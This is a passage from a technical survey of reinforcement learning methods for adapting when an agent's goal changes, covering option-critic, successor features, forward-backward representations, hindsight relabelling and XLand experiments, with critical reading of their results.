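Option-critic's options tend to become very short. If V(s′) is the value of the best available option, the current option's value can equal it but never exceed it. The bracket is then negative or 0, so training can raise the probability of stopping but not lower it. Estimation errors make this worse. Suppose two options are equally good but their estimated values fluctuate. Whenever the running option looks slightly worse, its probability of stopping rises, and when it looks better, nothing brings the probability back down. Raising the probability of stopping in each state from 0.1 to 0.7 shortens an option's average length from ten steps to about 1.4.

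The reward doesn't prevent this, because an agent can act perfectly well with single moves. Bacon and colleagues counter the drift by adding 0.01 to the bracket, so an option keeps running unless it is more than 0.01 worse than the alternative. Later methods give the agent a fixed penalty, called a deliberation cost, whenever an option stops. The penalty has little effect if it is too small and keeps the agent in options it should leave if it is too large.

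In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) train each option's termination rule without the reward, so that the option stops in a small, predictable set of states. They still use the reward to train its internal policy. In a four-room grid, these options stopped in a few compact areas, while option-critic with a deliberation cost mostly learned options that stopped everywhere or nowhere.

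The higher-level policy can also end up choosing one option most of the time. In an example from *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022), option-critic used one of its four options 88% of the time and never used two of the others. Chunduru and Precup's method gives each option only part of the input, and in the same example it used the four options 20%, 34%, 8% and 38% of the time.

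Either failure leaves little to reuse. If options last one step, the agent again has to choose in every cell, and choosing an option at random no longer moves it across a room. If one option does nearly everything, the agent is effectively following a flat policy.

### Moving the goal in the four-room grid

Bacon and colleagues tested recovery by placing the goal in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moving it to a random cell in the lower right room. Only the goal changed, while the walls and the one-in-three chance that a move would fail stayed the same. They compared option-critic with two flat learners, an actor-critic agent and SARSA (a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next). Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first goal about as fast as the flat learners and recovered faster after the change.

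This change is fairly easy to adapt to. The east doorway leads into the lower right room, so in the other three rooms most of the old moves still bring the agent closer to the new goal. The agent's behaviour has to change much only in the lower right room, where it had learned to walk up to the doorway. The experiment also has no agent that learns the new goal from scratch, so it shows that option-critic recovers faster than two other trained agents, but not that its earlier training helped.

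Option-critic did less well when the goal changes were harder. *The Eigenoption-Critic Framework* (2017) moves the goal to a random cell anywhere in the grid every 1,000 episodes, without telling the agent. With enough experience, option-critic performed best on the first goal, but on most later goals it did worse than a version that gave the options an extra reward for exploring, especially when the goal moved to a different room.

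Two other variants recovered faster than option-critic in the original test. *Soft Options Critic* (2019) keeps more randomness in the options' internal policies. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) changes the termination objective to make the options behave differently from one another, and its agent's advantage over option-critic averaged almost 70 steps across 300 runs. These comparisons show that the design of the options matters, but they involve only option-based agents.

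Harutyunyan and colleagues instead switched the goal among eight places every 20 episodes and gave its location to the higher-level values but not to the options, so the options had to be useful for all eight goals. Their method learned faster throughout than option-critic with a deliberation cost. They also measured how much the learned options sped up planning, averaged over every possible goal cell. Option-critic's options were only slightly better than single moves alone. Even options with random policies and random stopping rules improved on single moves, so some speedup in planning is not evidence that an agent has found useful skills.

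### Harder tasks and other agents

Ordinary option-critic updates only the option that is running. *Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021) instead updates every option at each step, in proportion to the probability that the agent would have been running it. If the current option stops with probability 0.5 and the agent then chooses evenly between that option and one other, the current option gets a weight of 0.75 and the other gets 0.25.

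In their four-room test, the goal moved after 500 episodes from the east doorway to a random cell in the lower left room. The experimenters also made the moves less reliable at that point, which changed the dynamics. Over 50 runs, both option-based agents did better than a flat actor-critic agent, and the new version reached option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes. Updating every option on every step made the options more alike, so the best setting in this grid updated them all only 30% of the time.

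They also ran tests with neural networks, some of which come closer to pure goal changes. In one, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and was then rewarded for running backwards. The new version adapted better than flat PPO and two other option-based agents, over ten runs. In another, a two-legged walker first learned to stand and then to walk, with a similar result. Several other tests didn't change the goal. One doubled gravity, and another put walls in the path of a simulated ant.

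In a Y-shaped maze that the agent saw through a camera, a flat PPO agent recovered well when the goal moved from the left arm to the right. The new option-based agent learned the first task more slowly, but its performance dropped less when the goal moved. In a harder task with two rooms, a red box stopped giving reward and a new blue box started to, and the option-based agents adapted better than the flat ones. The maze and the box task each had only six runs.

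The most recent test is *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, November 2026), which replaces the fixed deliberation cost with one that depends on the situation. The cost of stopping an option is the amount by which its value exceeds that of the best alternative, or 0 if an alternative is at least as good. An option that is clearly best therefore keeps running. When the goal moves and the option's value falls, the cost falls too, and the agent can switch more easily.

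The experiments used Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball with inertia through a maze of obstacles. After episode 250, either the goal moved or the obstacles changed. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the ball reached the goal, with the standard deviation across ten random seeds. The duration-based cost is an earlier method whose penalty shrinks as an option runs longer.

| Episodes | Fixed cost | Duration-based cost | Opportunity cost |
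|---|---|---|---|
| First 250, original layout | 92.6 ± 10.2 | 95.3 ± 3.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| First 10 after the goal moved | 18.0 ± 38.2 | 15.0 ± 26.8 | 52.0 ± 27.4 |
| All 250 after the goal moved | 87.8 ± 6.3 | 89.3 ± 11.0 | 96.8 ± 3.7 |
| First 10 after the obstacles changed | 87.0 ± 30.9 | 74.0 ± 31.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

Performance dropped far more right after the goal moved than right after the obstacles changed. The new method had a large lead after the goal moved, but results varied widely across seeds. A mean of 18 with a standard deviation of 38 is about what would result if two seeds succeeded 90% of the time and eight never succeeded. The new method's 34-point lead over the fixed cost is a little more than twice its standard error. It also did better on the first goal, so part of its lead may come from having learned the maze more thoroughly. The Pinball tests didn't include a flat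 learner or plain option-critic, so the result supports one termination cost over two others but isn't evidence that options help an agent recover.

Longer options are not better in themselves, as the same work's results in the four-room grid show. The goal didn't change during the test episodes. Plain option-critic's options lasted 1.5 steps on average, and the agent needed 27 steps to reach the goal. The duration-based cost lengthened the options to 27 steps, but the agent then took 69 steps to reach the goal. With the opportunity cost, options lasted 3 steps and the agent needed 19.

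### What extra options contribute

Bacon and colleagues' agents did better with more options, and researchers commonly took this as evidence for the value of acting over longer stretches. Liu and Jing tested that interpretation by changing one part of option-critic at a time. They used the four-room grid with the goal in the east doorway, trained 350 agents for each setting over 1,000 episodes, and then froze them. They calculated exactly how many steps each frozen agent would need to reach the goal, with no random actions inside the options. Except where noted, the results below are averages over five versions of the grid, which differ in whether and how moves can go wrong.

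The learned termination rule provably can't be a reliable source of gains. With training, it becomes more likely to stop the current option whenever continuing isn't strictly better than choosing again. If the agent picks its options using the same estimates, the current option is never better than the best one, so every option ends up lasting a single step.

In option-critic, the higher-level policy explores but the termination test doesn't, which can be harmful. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 three times in four, and a poor one always gives 0.5. The agent tries the good option twice, and once in 16 cases it gets nothing both times, so its estimate is 0. Later, while the agent is running the poor option, the exploration rule selects the good one again. The termination test compares 0.5 for continuing with 0 for switching and keeps the poor option running. This happens every time,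 so the agent loses an average of 0.25 per step forever. An agent that ended its option after every step would try the good one again and correct its estimate. Liu and Jing also give a case in which blocking exploration increases reward because the current option is the best.

On a version of the task with a penalty of 1 per step, when every option was forced to stop after one step, the steps needed fell from 963 with one option to 122 with eight. With learned termination, they fell from 962 to 117. With the original reward, and with performance measured during training, learned termination took 12–24% fewer steps than one-step termination with two options, about the same number with four, and 11–37% more with eight. Most of the benefit of adding options therefore remained when the options lasted only one step.

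Each option's internal policy is a softmax with a temperature so low that training multiplies differences in value by 250. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of just 0.008 raises the favored action's probability above 0.7, and 0.032 raises it above 0.999. The policy is then hard to change, as in the earlier softmax calculation. Early in training, the critic's value estimates carry almost no information, so the first action that looks good is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call a state *necrotic* for an option if the option has settled there on an action that no optimal policy would take. In the step-cost version, about 59% of states were necrotic for a typical option, whether the agent had one option or eight.

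To check whether a lack of exploration was the cause, they trained agents for 500 episodes, copied them, and continued with two versions. One took a random action 10% of the time while running an option, and the other took none. The table gives the steps each version then needed in a test with the original reward and no random actions inside the options.

| Number of options | Trained without random actions | Random actions in the second half of training |
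|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

With exploration, a single option needed 55 steps instead of 307, and all 350 agents improved. One option trained with exploration did as well as eight trained without it. With eight options, exploration slightly hurt performance, probably because the options had to share the same amount of experience. Liu and Jing found similar gains using neural networks in a continuous version of the grid, where one option without extra exploration almost always reached the 1,000-step limit. Adding random actions cut this to 250–300 steps, and an entropy bonus cut it to 156–207.

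Extra options help an agent that doesn't explore by acting as spare copies. Each option was as bad as an agent's only option would be, but the options failed in different places, so a state was lost only when all of them failed there. In the version of the grid where a move sends the agent to a random cell half the time, the share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 37% with two, 16% with four and 4% with eight. If the failures had been completely independent, the share with eight would have been 1.5%.

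A good option helps only if the agent chooses it. With eight options, the higher-level policy picked a necrotic option in 43% of states even though a usable one was available, so it chose a usable option in only about 53% of states. An agent with one option had a usable option in 41% of states.

### What this might mean for the goal-change results

Liu and Jing never move the goal, so any conclusion about recovery is an inference from their results. The most direct inference concerns the original test by Bacon and colleagues, which used the same low temperature for the options and both flat learners. With these settings, an agent with one option is nearly the same as the flat actor-critic, and Liu and Jing show that such an agent gets stuck on bad actions even when the goal is fixed. SARSA, the other flat learner, chose actions by the same kind of rule, based on its value estimates. If its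 estimates for two actions differ by 0.01, it takes the better one about 22,000 times as often, so it hardly explores once it has learned the goal.

Option-critic also explored by picking an option at random in 10% of its higher-level choices. Its options chose different actions in many states, so a random option often meant a different action. Its faster recovery may therefore come from extra exploration and spare policies rather than from skills that carried over to the new goal. Adding randomness or a reward for exploring made some variants recover even faster, which is consistent with this explanation.

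The inference is weaker for the neural-network experiments. Flat PPO on the half-cheetah doesn't use the low-temperature softmax, and Liu and Jing didn't test agents like it. But the half-cheetah agents trained without an entropy bonus, so exploration could still explain part of the difference between the flat and option-based agents.

A direct test would move the goal for three agents: a flat learner that keeps taking 10% random actions, an agent with one option and the same rate of random actions, and an agent with four options that each last several steps. If the agent with four options recovered no faster than the other two, exploration would be enough to explain the earlier results. None of the option-critic experiments described here includes this comparison.

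The inference doesn't apply to hand-designed doorway options. They take the agent to the right doorway from the first episode, so they don't need extra copies to compensate for bad actions. They also last long enough that one random choice can take the agent into another room.

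## Separating knowledge of the world from the goal

Options separate how to reach a place from the choice of where to go. An agent can also store knowledge that doesn't depend on the goal, such as a map or a prediction of what it will encounter if it behaves a certain way. That knowledge stays correct when the goal changes, and the agent can use it to work out its new behaviour.

### A rat and a hidden platform

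In a standard test, a rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. If the platform stays in one place, rats take nearly direct paths after about ten trials. In a harder version, experimenters move the platform every day and give each rat four trials a day. At first the rats learn each new position gradually, but after several days they swim almost straight to it on the second trial of the day.

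Foster, Morris and Dayan (2000) simulated both tests in *A model of hippocampally dependent navigation, using the temporal difference learning rule*. The first part of their simulated rat is an actor-critic agent that takes its position in the pool as input. It learns to reach the fixed platform but adapts poorly when the platform moves, because its values and policy are specific to the old location.

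The second part learns coordinates. *Hippocampal Model of Rat Spatial Abilities Using Temporal Difference Learning*, an earlier conference paper by Foster, Morris and Dayan, explains that the model compares how far the simulated rat has felt itself move with the change in its estimated x and y, and corrects the estimates until the two match. This learning doesn't use reward. When the rat finds the platform, it remembers the coordinates there, and on the next trial it subtracts its current coordinates from them to get a heading. It can follow this heading or choose one of eight ordinary swimming directions, and it follows the heading more often as the heading proves reliable. After some days of practice, the simulated rat needs only one visit to learn a new platform's location, as real rats do.

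Real rats soon give up on a platform that has moved, but the simulated actor-critic agent took far longer, so the modellers reset its values and policy whenever it found the platform in a new place. The coordinates therefore explain how the rat learns the new position so fast, but not how it abandons the old one. Even the real rats didn't abandon it at once, since they still aimed for the previous day's platform on the first trial of each day. Heading straight for the goal also works only in open water. In the four-room grid, it would often point the agent at a wall.

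### Planning again with a model of the world

The most complete way to separate knowledge from the goal is to learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. When the reward changes, the agent keeps the model, puts in the new reward and recalculates its values without taking another step in the environment.

In the four-room grid, one sweep of this calculation sets the value of each cell to the value of the best move from it. With 104 cells and four moves, each sweep takes 416 small calculations. Accurate values spread one cell per sweep, so if the new goal is 14 steps from the start, the agent needs 14 sweeps, or about 5,800 calculations. That takes little computing time, but a robot with a camera has far too many possible states to sweep through.

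Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, give two drawbacks of world models: the agent has to plan again for every new reward, and predicting accurately over long stretches has proved difficult. Because small errors add up, a model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets only about 60% of 50-step sequences entirely right.

### Successor features

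An approach that needs less computation is to store the long-run results of a policy instead of its single steps. In 1993 Dayan proposed the successor representation, which holds, for each starting state, the expected number of future visits to every state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these numbers by the reward in each state and adding up the results gives the policy's value. If the reward changes, the expected visits under that policy stay the same, so only this last calculation has to be redone. The table can be large, though. In the four-room grid it has 104 × 104 entries, or nearly 11,000.

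Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) generalised the idea in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each step by a short list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

Suppose an agent can pick up apples and keys. The first feature is 1 when it picks up an apple, the second is 1 when it picks up a key, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights w hold how much an apple and a key are currently worth, so changing the goal means changing w.

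If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are the features the agent meets at successive steps, the value of an action under a policy π is

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …]
= E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …]
= E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w
= ψ(s, a) · w

where E is the average over what may happen. The step from the second line to the third works because w is the same at every step. The result ψ holds the successor features: the discounted number of apples and the discounted number of keys that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows π. It depends on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the reward.

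The agent learns ψ much as a Q-learning agent learns values, with the features in the place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α [φ + γ ψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a)]

Here π(s′) is the action that the policy takes in the next state. The weights come from a simple prediction problem, in which the agent compares the reward it received with the reward it predicted:

w ← w + η (r − φ · w) φ

Suppose keys used to give no reward and now give a reward of 1. With a learning rate η of 0.5, collecting three keys raises their weight to 0.875, which updates the value of every action in every state at once. An ordinary Q-learning agent would have to propagate the change back one step at a time.

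The agent still has to pick up a key to learn that keys now give reward. If its old policy never goes near one, it will discover that apples no longer give reward, but not what does. Successor features speed up adaptation after the agent has encountered the new reward, but they don't help it explore to find that reward.

### Choosing among stored policies

Knowing the value of an old policy under the new goal doesn't make it a good policy. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies, each with its own ψ, and combine them by generalised policy improvement. In every state, the agent calculates the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value of all:

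π(s) = argmax over a of [max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w]

In the example, policy 1 is good at gathering apples and policy 2 is good at gathering keys. The table gives each policy's successor features for the two actions in one state, and the resulting values for three goals.

| Stored policy | Action | ψ (apples, keys) | w = (1, 0.2) | w = (0.5, 1) | w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | **0.92** | 0.55 | −1.0 |
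| 1 | 2 | (0.7, 0) | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.16 | 0.35 | **−0.4** |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0.9) | 0.18 | **0.90** | −0.9 |

When apples are worth 1 and keys 0.2, the highest value is 0.92 and the agent takes action 1. When apples are worth 0.5 and keys 1, it takes action 2. It makes both choices without further learning, even though it has practised neither goal.

The third goal penalises both kinds of object. Suppose there is a path after action 2 that avoids them all, so the best possible value is 0. Neither stored policy takes that path, because each gathers objects. The highest value in the column is −0.4, so the agent wrongly takes action 1.

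Barreto and colleagues prove that, from every state, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can be better than all of them because the agent can follow different policies in different parts of the world. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. Overestimates do the most harm because taking the maximum tends to select them.

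### How far a new goal can be from the old ones

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. Suppose the agent has stored the best policies for goals w₁, w₂ and so on. On a new goal w, its loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × min ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and the minimum picks out the nearest known goal. The closer the new goal is to one that the agent has already mastered, the smaller the possible loss.

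In the example, let policies 1 and 2 be the best ones for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The three new goals are then 0.2, 0.5 and 2.24 away from the nearest known goal. With γ at 0.9, φ_max at 1 and no estimation error, the loss is at most 4, 10 and 45. These limits are very loose, given that the values in the table never exceed 1. No return can be larger in size than φ_max × ‖w‖ / (1 − γ), so no policy can lose more than twice that amount. For the third goal that is 28, so the theorem's limit of 45 adds nothing. The theorem improves on the general limit only when the new goal is nearer to a known goal than to zero.

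The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In the first, an agent moved through four connected rooms containing 12 objects of three classes, on its way to a fixed goal region that always gave a reward of 1. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters started a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class of object, and nothing else changed over the 250 tasks. As a baseline, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned each task from scratch with new weights. An older method that reuses whole policies collected about twice as much reward as Q-learning, and the successor-feature agents collected more than twice as much as the older method.

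The tally starts with the first task, so it includes the training in which the agents built up their stored policies. One version learned its own features from data gathered by Q-learning in the first 20 tasks. It received no reward during those tasks but still finished far ahead. However, the set-up suited the method. The experimenters told the agents whenever the task changed and put no limit on the number of stored policies, and each new task changed only the rewards for the same objects.

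In the second experiment, a simulated two-jointed arm had to reach a target. As the agent trained on four targets, its performance also improved on eight others it had never practised. Here the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test goals into the features before training.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two main limits of successor features. The first is that someone has to define the features in advance, and they may miss something that later matters. If collecting coins starts to earn reward and no feature counts coins, no choice of w can express the new goal. The second, which the third goal in the table shows, is that successor features evaluate old policies quickly but don't produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward.

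### The option keyboard

In 2019, Barreto and other colleagues proposed the option keyboard, which produces more behaviours from the same stored policies. A higher-level policy chooses a weight vector, generalised policy improvement turns it into behaviour for a while, and the higher-level policy chooses again. Each weight vector therefore defines an option, and the stored policies are like keys that the agent can press together as a chord.

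The weights no longer have to match the reward. With w = (1, −3), the highest value in the earlier example is 0.7, for action 2 under policy 1. Although policy 1 itself would have taken action 1, the agent takes action 2 and goes for apples by the route without keys, which it was never trained to do.

The higher-level policy can also handle rewards that no fixed w can express. Suppose the agent earns 1 for picking up whichever object it holds fewer of. It can choose the weights (1, 0) when it is short of apples and (0, 1) when it is short of keys. If the rule changes so that it needs two keys for each apple, it keeps its stored policies and only has to relearn when to use each set of weights. This approach still depends on having suitable features and a varied enough set of policies.

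### Predictions that outlive a policy

Each ψ describes one policy, so an agent that learns a new goal by adjusting its old policy makes its predictions outdated. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, try to make the predictions less sensitive to policy changes by calculating them over options. The best moves in a room depend on the goal, but the agent keeps using the same doorways.

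Their matrix counts the discounted future visits of an agent that chooses among options as well as single moves. For each choice, it adds the visits during the option to the discounted visits after the option ends. The agent describes each state by its row in the matrix and learns action values as weighted sums of the row's entries.

In the main test, the agents learned to reach one goal in a four-room grid, ten steps from the start, and then a second one, 18 steps away, with everything else unchanged. All the agents had the same eight options, which came from the movement patterns of a random walk and did not end at either goal. Over 20 runs, agents with the hierarchical matrix needed significantly fewer episodes on the second goal, relative to the first, than agents with the ordinary successor representation (p = 0.008). Their matrix also changed less between goals. The advantage was smaller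 but still significant when the agents had to construct their options during learning (p = 0.026).

The baseline agent, which used a separate entry for each cell, also kept its weights from the first goal. The test therefore shows faster recovery than two other trained agents, but it included no agent that learned the second goal from scratch.

Yu and Lengyel also built matrices in advance from a set of practice goals and broke them down into simpler features. The hierarchical features led to the fastest learning, but the statistics are hard to interpret. They report p-values down to about 10⁻¹⁸ for 20 runs, but a signed-rank test on 20 pairs can't give a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so they probably treated several measurements from each run as independent samples.

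A comparison using ten runs tested generalised policy improvement, which combines stored policies. This method needs to know the reward, so the agent first had to find the new goal by ordinary learning. It then did about as well as the hierarchical features alone (p = 0.199, though a real difference is still possible with only ten runs). Agents with both stored policies and hierarchical features were faster than agents with the features alone (p = 0.003 and 0.007 for two versions), so stored policies and a stable description of the states seem to help in different ways.

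### When the dynamics change too

All these methods assume that the world behaves as it did when the agent made its predictions. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) adds a second condition, that there is only one decision maker. If other learning agents share the environment, their changing behaviour makes stored predictions wrong even when the physics stays the same.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee for generalised policy improvement to changed dynamics. Its upper bound on the loss grows with the mismatch between the old and new transition probabilities, and reduces to the earlier guarantee when those probabilities are the same.

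Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, let the dynamics drift continuously. Their agent has a network that takes w as an input and predicts successor features, followed by a chain of up to nine slower copies. Only the first network learns from experience. After each update, every network in the chain moves a little towards its neighbours, and each changes about four times more slowly than the one before it. The slow copies keep predictions that have held for a long time and pull the fast network back towards them.

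One of their two environments included a goal change. The agent saw four rooms through a camera and earned 1 for reaching a green box and −1 for a yellow one. After 5 million frames the rewards swapped, and the agent went through this pair of tasks twice. The floor was also slippery, so a random action sometimes replaced the chosen one, with a probability that drifted between 0 and 45%. Over five runs, agents with the chain of successor features learned fastest, followed by agents with a chain of ordinary action-value networks. Both did better than an agent whose last layer the experimenters reset halfway through.

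The floor changed along with the reward, so the result can't be attributed to either change alone. The experiment also has no agent that learns each task from scratch. In the other environment, simulated bodies walked or ran while their mass drifted, and the goal stayed the same. The chain worked best on ordinary action values when the mass changed mildly, but successor features did best when the changes were moderate or severe. Six or nine copies did better than three, and the competing networks still did worse when enlarged.

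Chua and colleagues conclude that when change is gradual, keeping knowledge matters more than restoring plasticity, the ability to learn. That fits Liu and Mou's finding that networks lose little plasticity when tasks change gradually, though Chua and colleagues didn't measure plasticity directly.

### One model for every reward

A store of policies covers only the goals near those it has practised. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representations replace the store with a continuous family of policies, and learn the features as well. The agent first explores without any reward and learns two functions. The backward function B(s, a) describes a state and action as a place to arrive at. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where the agent goes from there if it follows the policy numbered z, a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers. Training makes their product F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)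 match the discounted future visits to s′ and a′, relative to how common that pair is in the data. The policy is defined by F itself:

π_z(s) = argmax over a of F(s, a, z) · z

When a reward arrives, the agent averages the reward times B over its data:

z = E[r(s, a) B(s, a)]

It then follows π_z without any further learning or planning. To reach a particular state, it simply uses that state's B as z.

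The method works because a policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its expected future visits to a state times the reward there. With this z, F(s, a, z) · z is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π_z, under the new reward. Since π_z always takes the action with the highest such value, choosing differently in any state can't improve it, so it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this holds for every possible reward if the match is exact.

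The match is exact only if z has at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, as Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* That means 416 dimensions in the four-room grid, and infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already pointed out that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0, and that the method needs good exploration to begin with. An agent that doesn't know the new reward function also has to collect samples of it before it can calculate z.

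Zheng and colleagues also found a problem in the training. F and the policy depend on each other, so each keeps shifting as the other changes. In a test with only three states and three actions, the method still hadn't settled on the correct answer after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the future visits of one fixed policy, the one that gathered the data. This removes the circular dependence, and in the same test the errors fell below one in ten million. However, the agent improves on the data-gathering policy only once, which may not be enough to reach the best behaviour.

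They compared the methods in ten simulated domains, testing four or five rewards in each without training on any of those rewards. They reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks. The table gives average scores for five domains over eight runs. The first three rows use a different scale from the last two.

| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best other method |
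|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 ± 31 | 645 ± 15 | 546 ± 37 |
| Two-legged runner | 271 ± 46 | 378 ± 56 | 187 ± 13 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 ± 40 | 379 ± 26 | 619 ± 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 ± 5 | 30 ± 9 | 34 ± 2 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 | 30 ± 8 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average gain over forward-backward representations of 24% in one place and 1.4 times in another. Most of the gain comes from the first two rows. On the cube, both versions nearly always failed, while a method that learns distances between states did much better. The reward there is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so z contains very little information. On the walker, the best method also beat both versions by a wide margin, so no single method is reliably the best for new rewards.

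A simpler way of learning the features may work as well. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains them to predict the agent's next state in compressed form. With this objective alone, the features become too similar to express different rewards, so the method adds a penalty that keeps them distinct. The resulting agents perform competitively with those trained by more complex methods.

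The largest demonstration so far controls a simulated human body with 23 powered parts. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) argue that random exploration rarely produces anything useful with a body this unstable, and that a forward-backward model on its own tends to collapse to a few poor policies. They therefore added a large collection of human motion recordings. A second network learns to distinguish the model's movements from the recorded ones, and the policies receive a bonus when their movements are hard to distinguish from the recordings.

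Meta Motivo accepts a motion to copy, a pose to reach or a reward function, and acts on it without further training. It performed competitively with methods trained separately for each task and better than other methods that train without rewards. It does less well on movements very different from its recordings, and it doesn't navigate or handle objects. *OMG* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, says that Meta Motivo and a similar model, BFM-Zero, mostly make basic movements reusable, close to the level of the joints. Fetching a cup from another room would still require a higher-level system to choose the movements.

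## Goal-conditioned controllers and learned spaces of skills

Meta Motivo is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal input is a vector. Most such agents take a simpler input, such as coordinates, and train with a goal that varies between episodes. They learn one set of values, Q(s, a, g), for all goals.

Giving the agent its goal as an input solves the problem of outdated values. At the junction with two actions, the agent keeps four estimates: the values of left and right when the reward is on the left, and the values of both when it is on the right. When the reward moves, the agent uses the other pair and has nothing to unlearn. But it must have practised both goals beforehand, and someone has to tell it which one applies.

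### Turning failures into practice

An agent rewarded only at the goal learns nothing from most attempts, because they fail. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion strings, so the agent will practically never see any reward but −1, however well it explores.

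Their solution is to relabel failed attempts. If the agent aimed for string g and ended at string s_T, it stores every step of the episode in its replay buffer twice, once with g as the goal and once with s_T. Under the second label, the attempt succeeded. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. An agent in the four-room grid that sets out for the south-west room and ends up in the north-east one has still found a route to the north-east room. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that a different policy chose, so relabelling suits Q-learning and SAC but not PPO. DQN solved the task for strings of up to 50 bits with relabelling, but only up to 13 bits without it.

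Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a given position, with the target position as an input. An actor-critic agent with a replay buffer learned none of the three tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all of them with it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. With rewards based on the distance to the target, which designers often use to guide an agent, the agent failed on every task, with or without relabelling. The agent also learned faster when the target varied than when it was fixed, so practising with many goals helped even if the designer cared about only one.

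Recent methods still build on this step. For each moment in an attempt, *GCHR* (2025) collects the goals that the agent later reached and picks one as the new label. All such methods need a rule that gives, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. This is easy when goals are positions, but harder when a goal depends on the whole route, such as gathering apples while avoiding keys.

### A new goal in the middle of an episode

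The most direct test of a goal change comes from XLand, a simulated 3D world in which players move around, carry objects and pursue goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on 700,000 games. Each goal is a logical combination of relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent receives it as an input at every step.

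During training, the goal never changed within an episode. For the test, the experimenters sampled 500 tasks with one-relation goals and made the episodes 1.5 times their usual length. They replaced the goal after the first third of each episode and counted only the rewards after the switch. For comparison, they ran the same agent with its memory wiped at the switch, as if it were starting afresh with the new goal. The agent performed almost identically with and without the wipe.

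The network's weights stayed fixed during this test, so no learning took place. The result means that nothing left in the agent's memory from pursuing one goal interfered with the next. The tasks were also fairly simple, and any other players stood still.

The agent could cope because both goals came from a vocabulary it had trained on. XLand's goals use a fixed list of relations (near, on, seeing, holding and their opposites) between players, floors and objects of three colours and four shapes. This vocabulary can't express a goal such as throwing a cube as far as possible, so nobody could give the agent that goal. The agent also doesn't receive the reward as an input, so if a designer changed what earned reward but left the goal input alone, the agent would keep pursuing the old goal until someone retrained it.

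An agent can fail at an ordinary goal, stated in terms it knows, if the situation is unfamiliar. In one hand-made task, the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player was programmed to follow the agent, which could have led it there but never did. In other tasks the agent fell into a chasm and got stuck, having never encountered a place it couldn't escape in training.

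Fine-tuning helped a great deal with such tasks. Stooke and colleagues continued training the agent on individual hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, which took about half an hour of computing. Its score rose from 39% to 77% of a generous upper limit on the possible reward. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored about 9% and earned no reward on most tasks. The fine-tuned agent also learned to lead the other player to the target floor.

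These results are much better than those from fine-tuning in most of the experiments described earlier, where the agents had usually mastered one task or a few. An agent trained on 700,000 games probably has some behaviour close to what a new task needs. However, the comparison measures weak transfer, since it doesn't count the training steps in those games.

In robotics, the goal input is now often a written instruction, as in the large robot models that Hu and colleagues trained. Such an input alone doesn't prevent forgetting, because updates for one goal can still disrupt shared weights that another goal depends on. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, PPO forgot its first task even though the state identified the current one.

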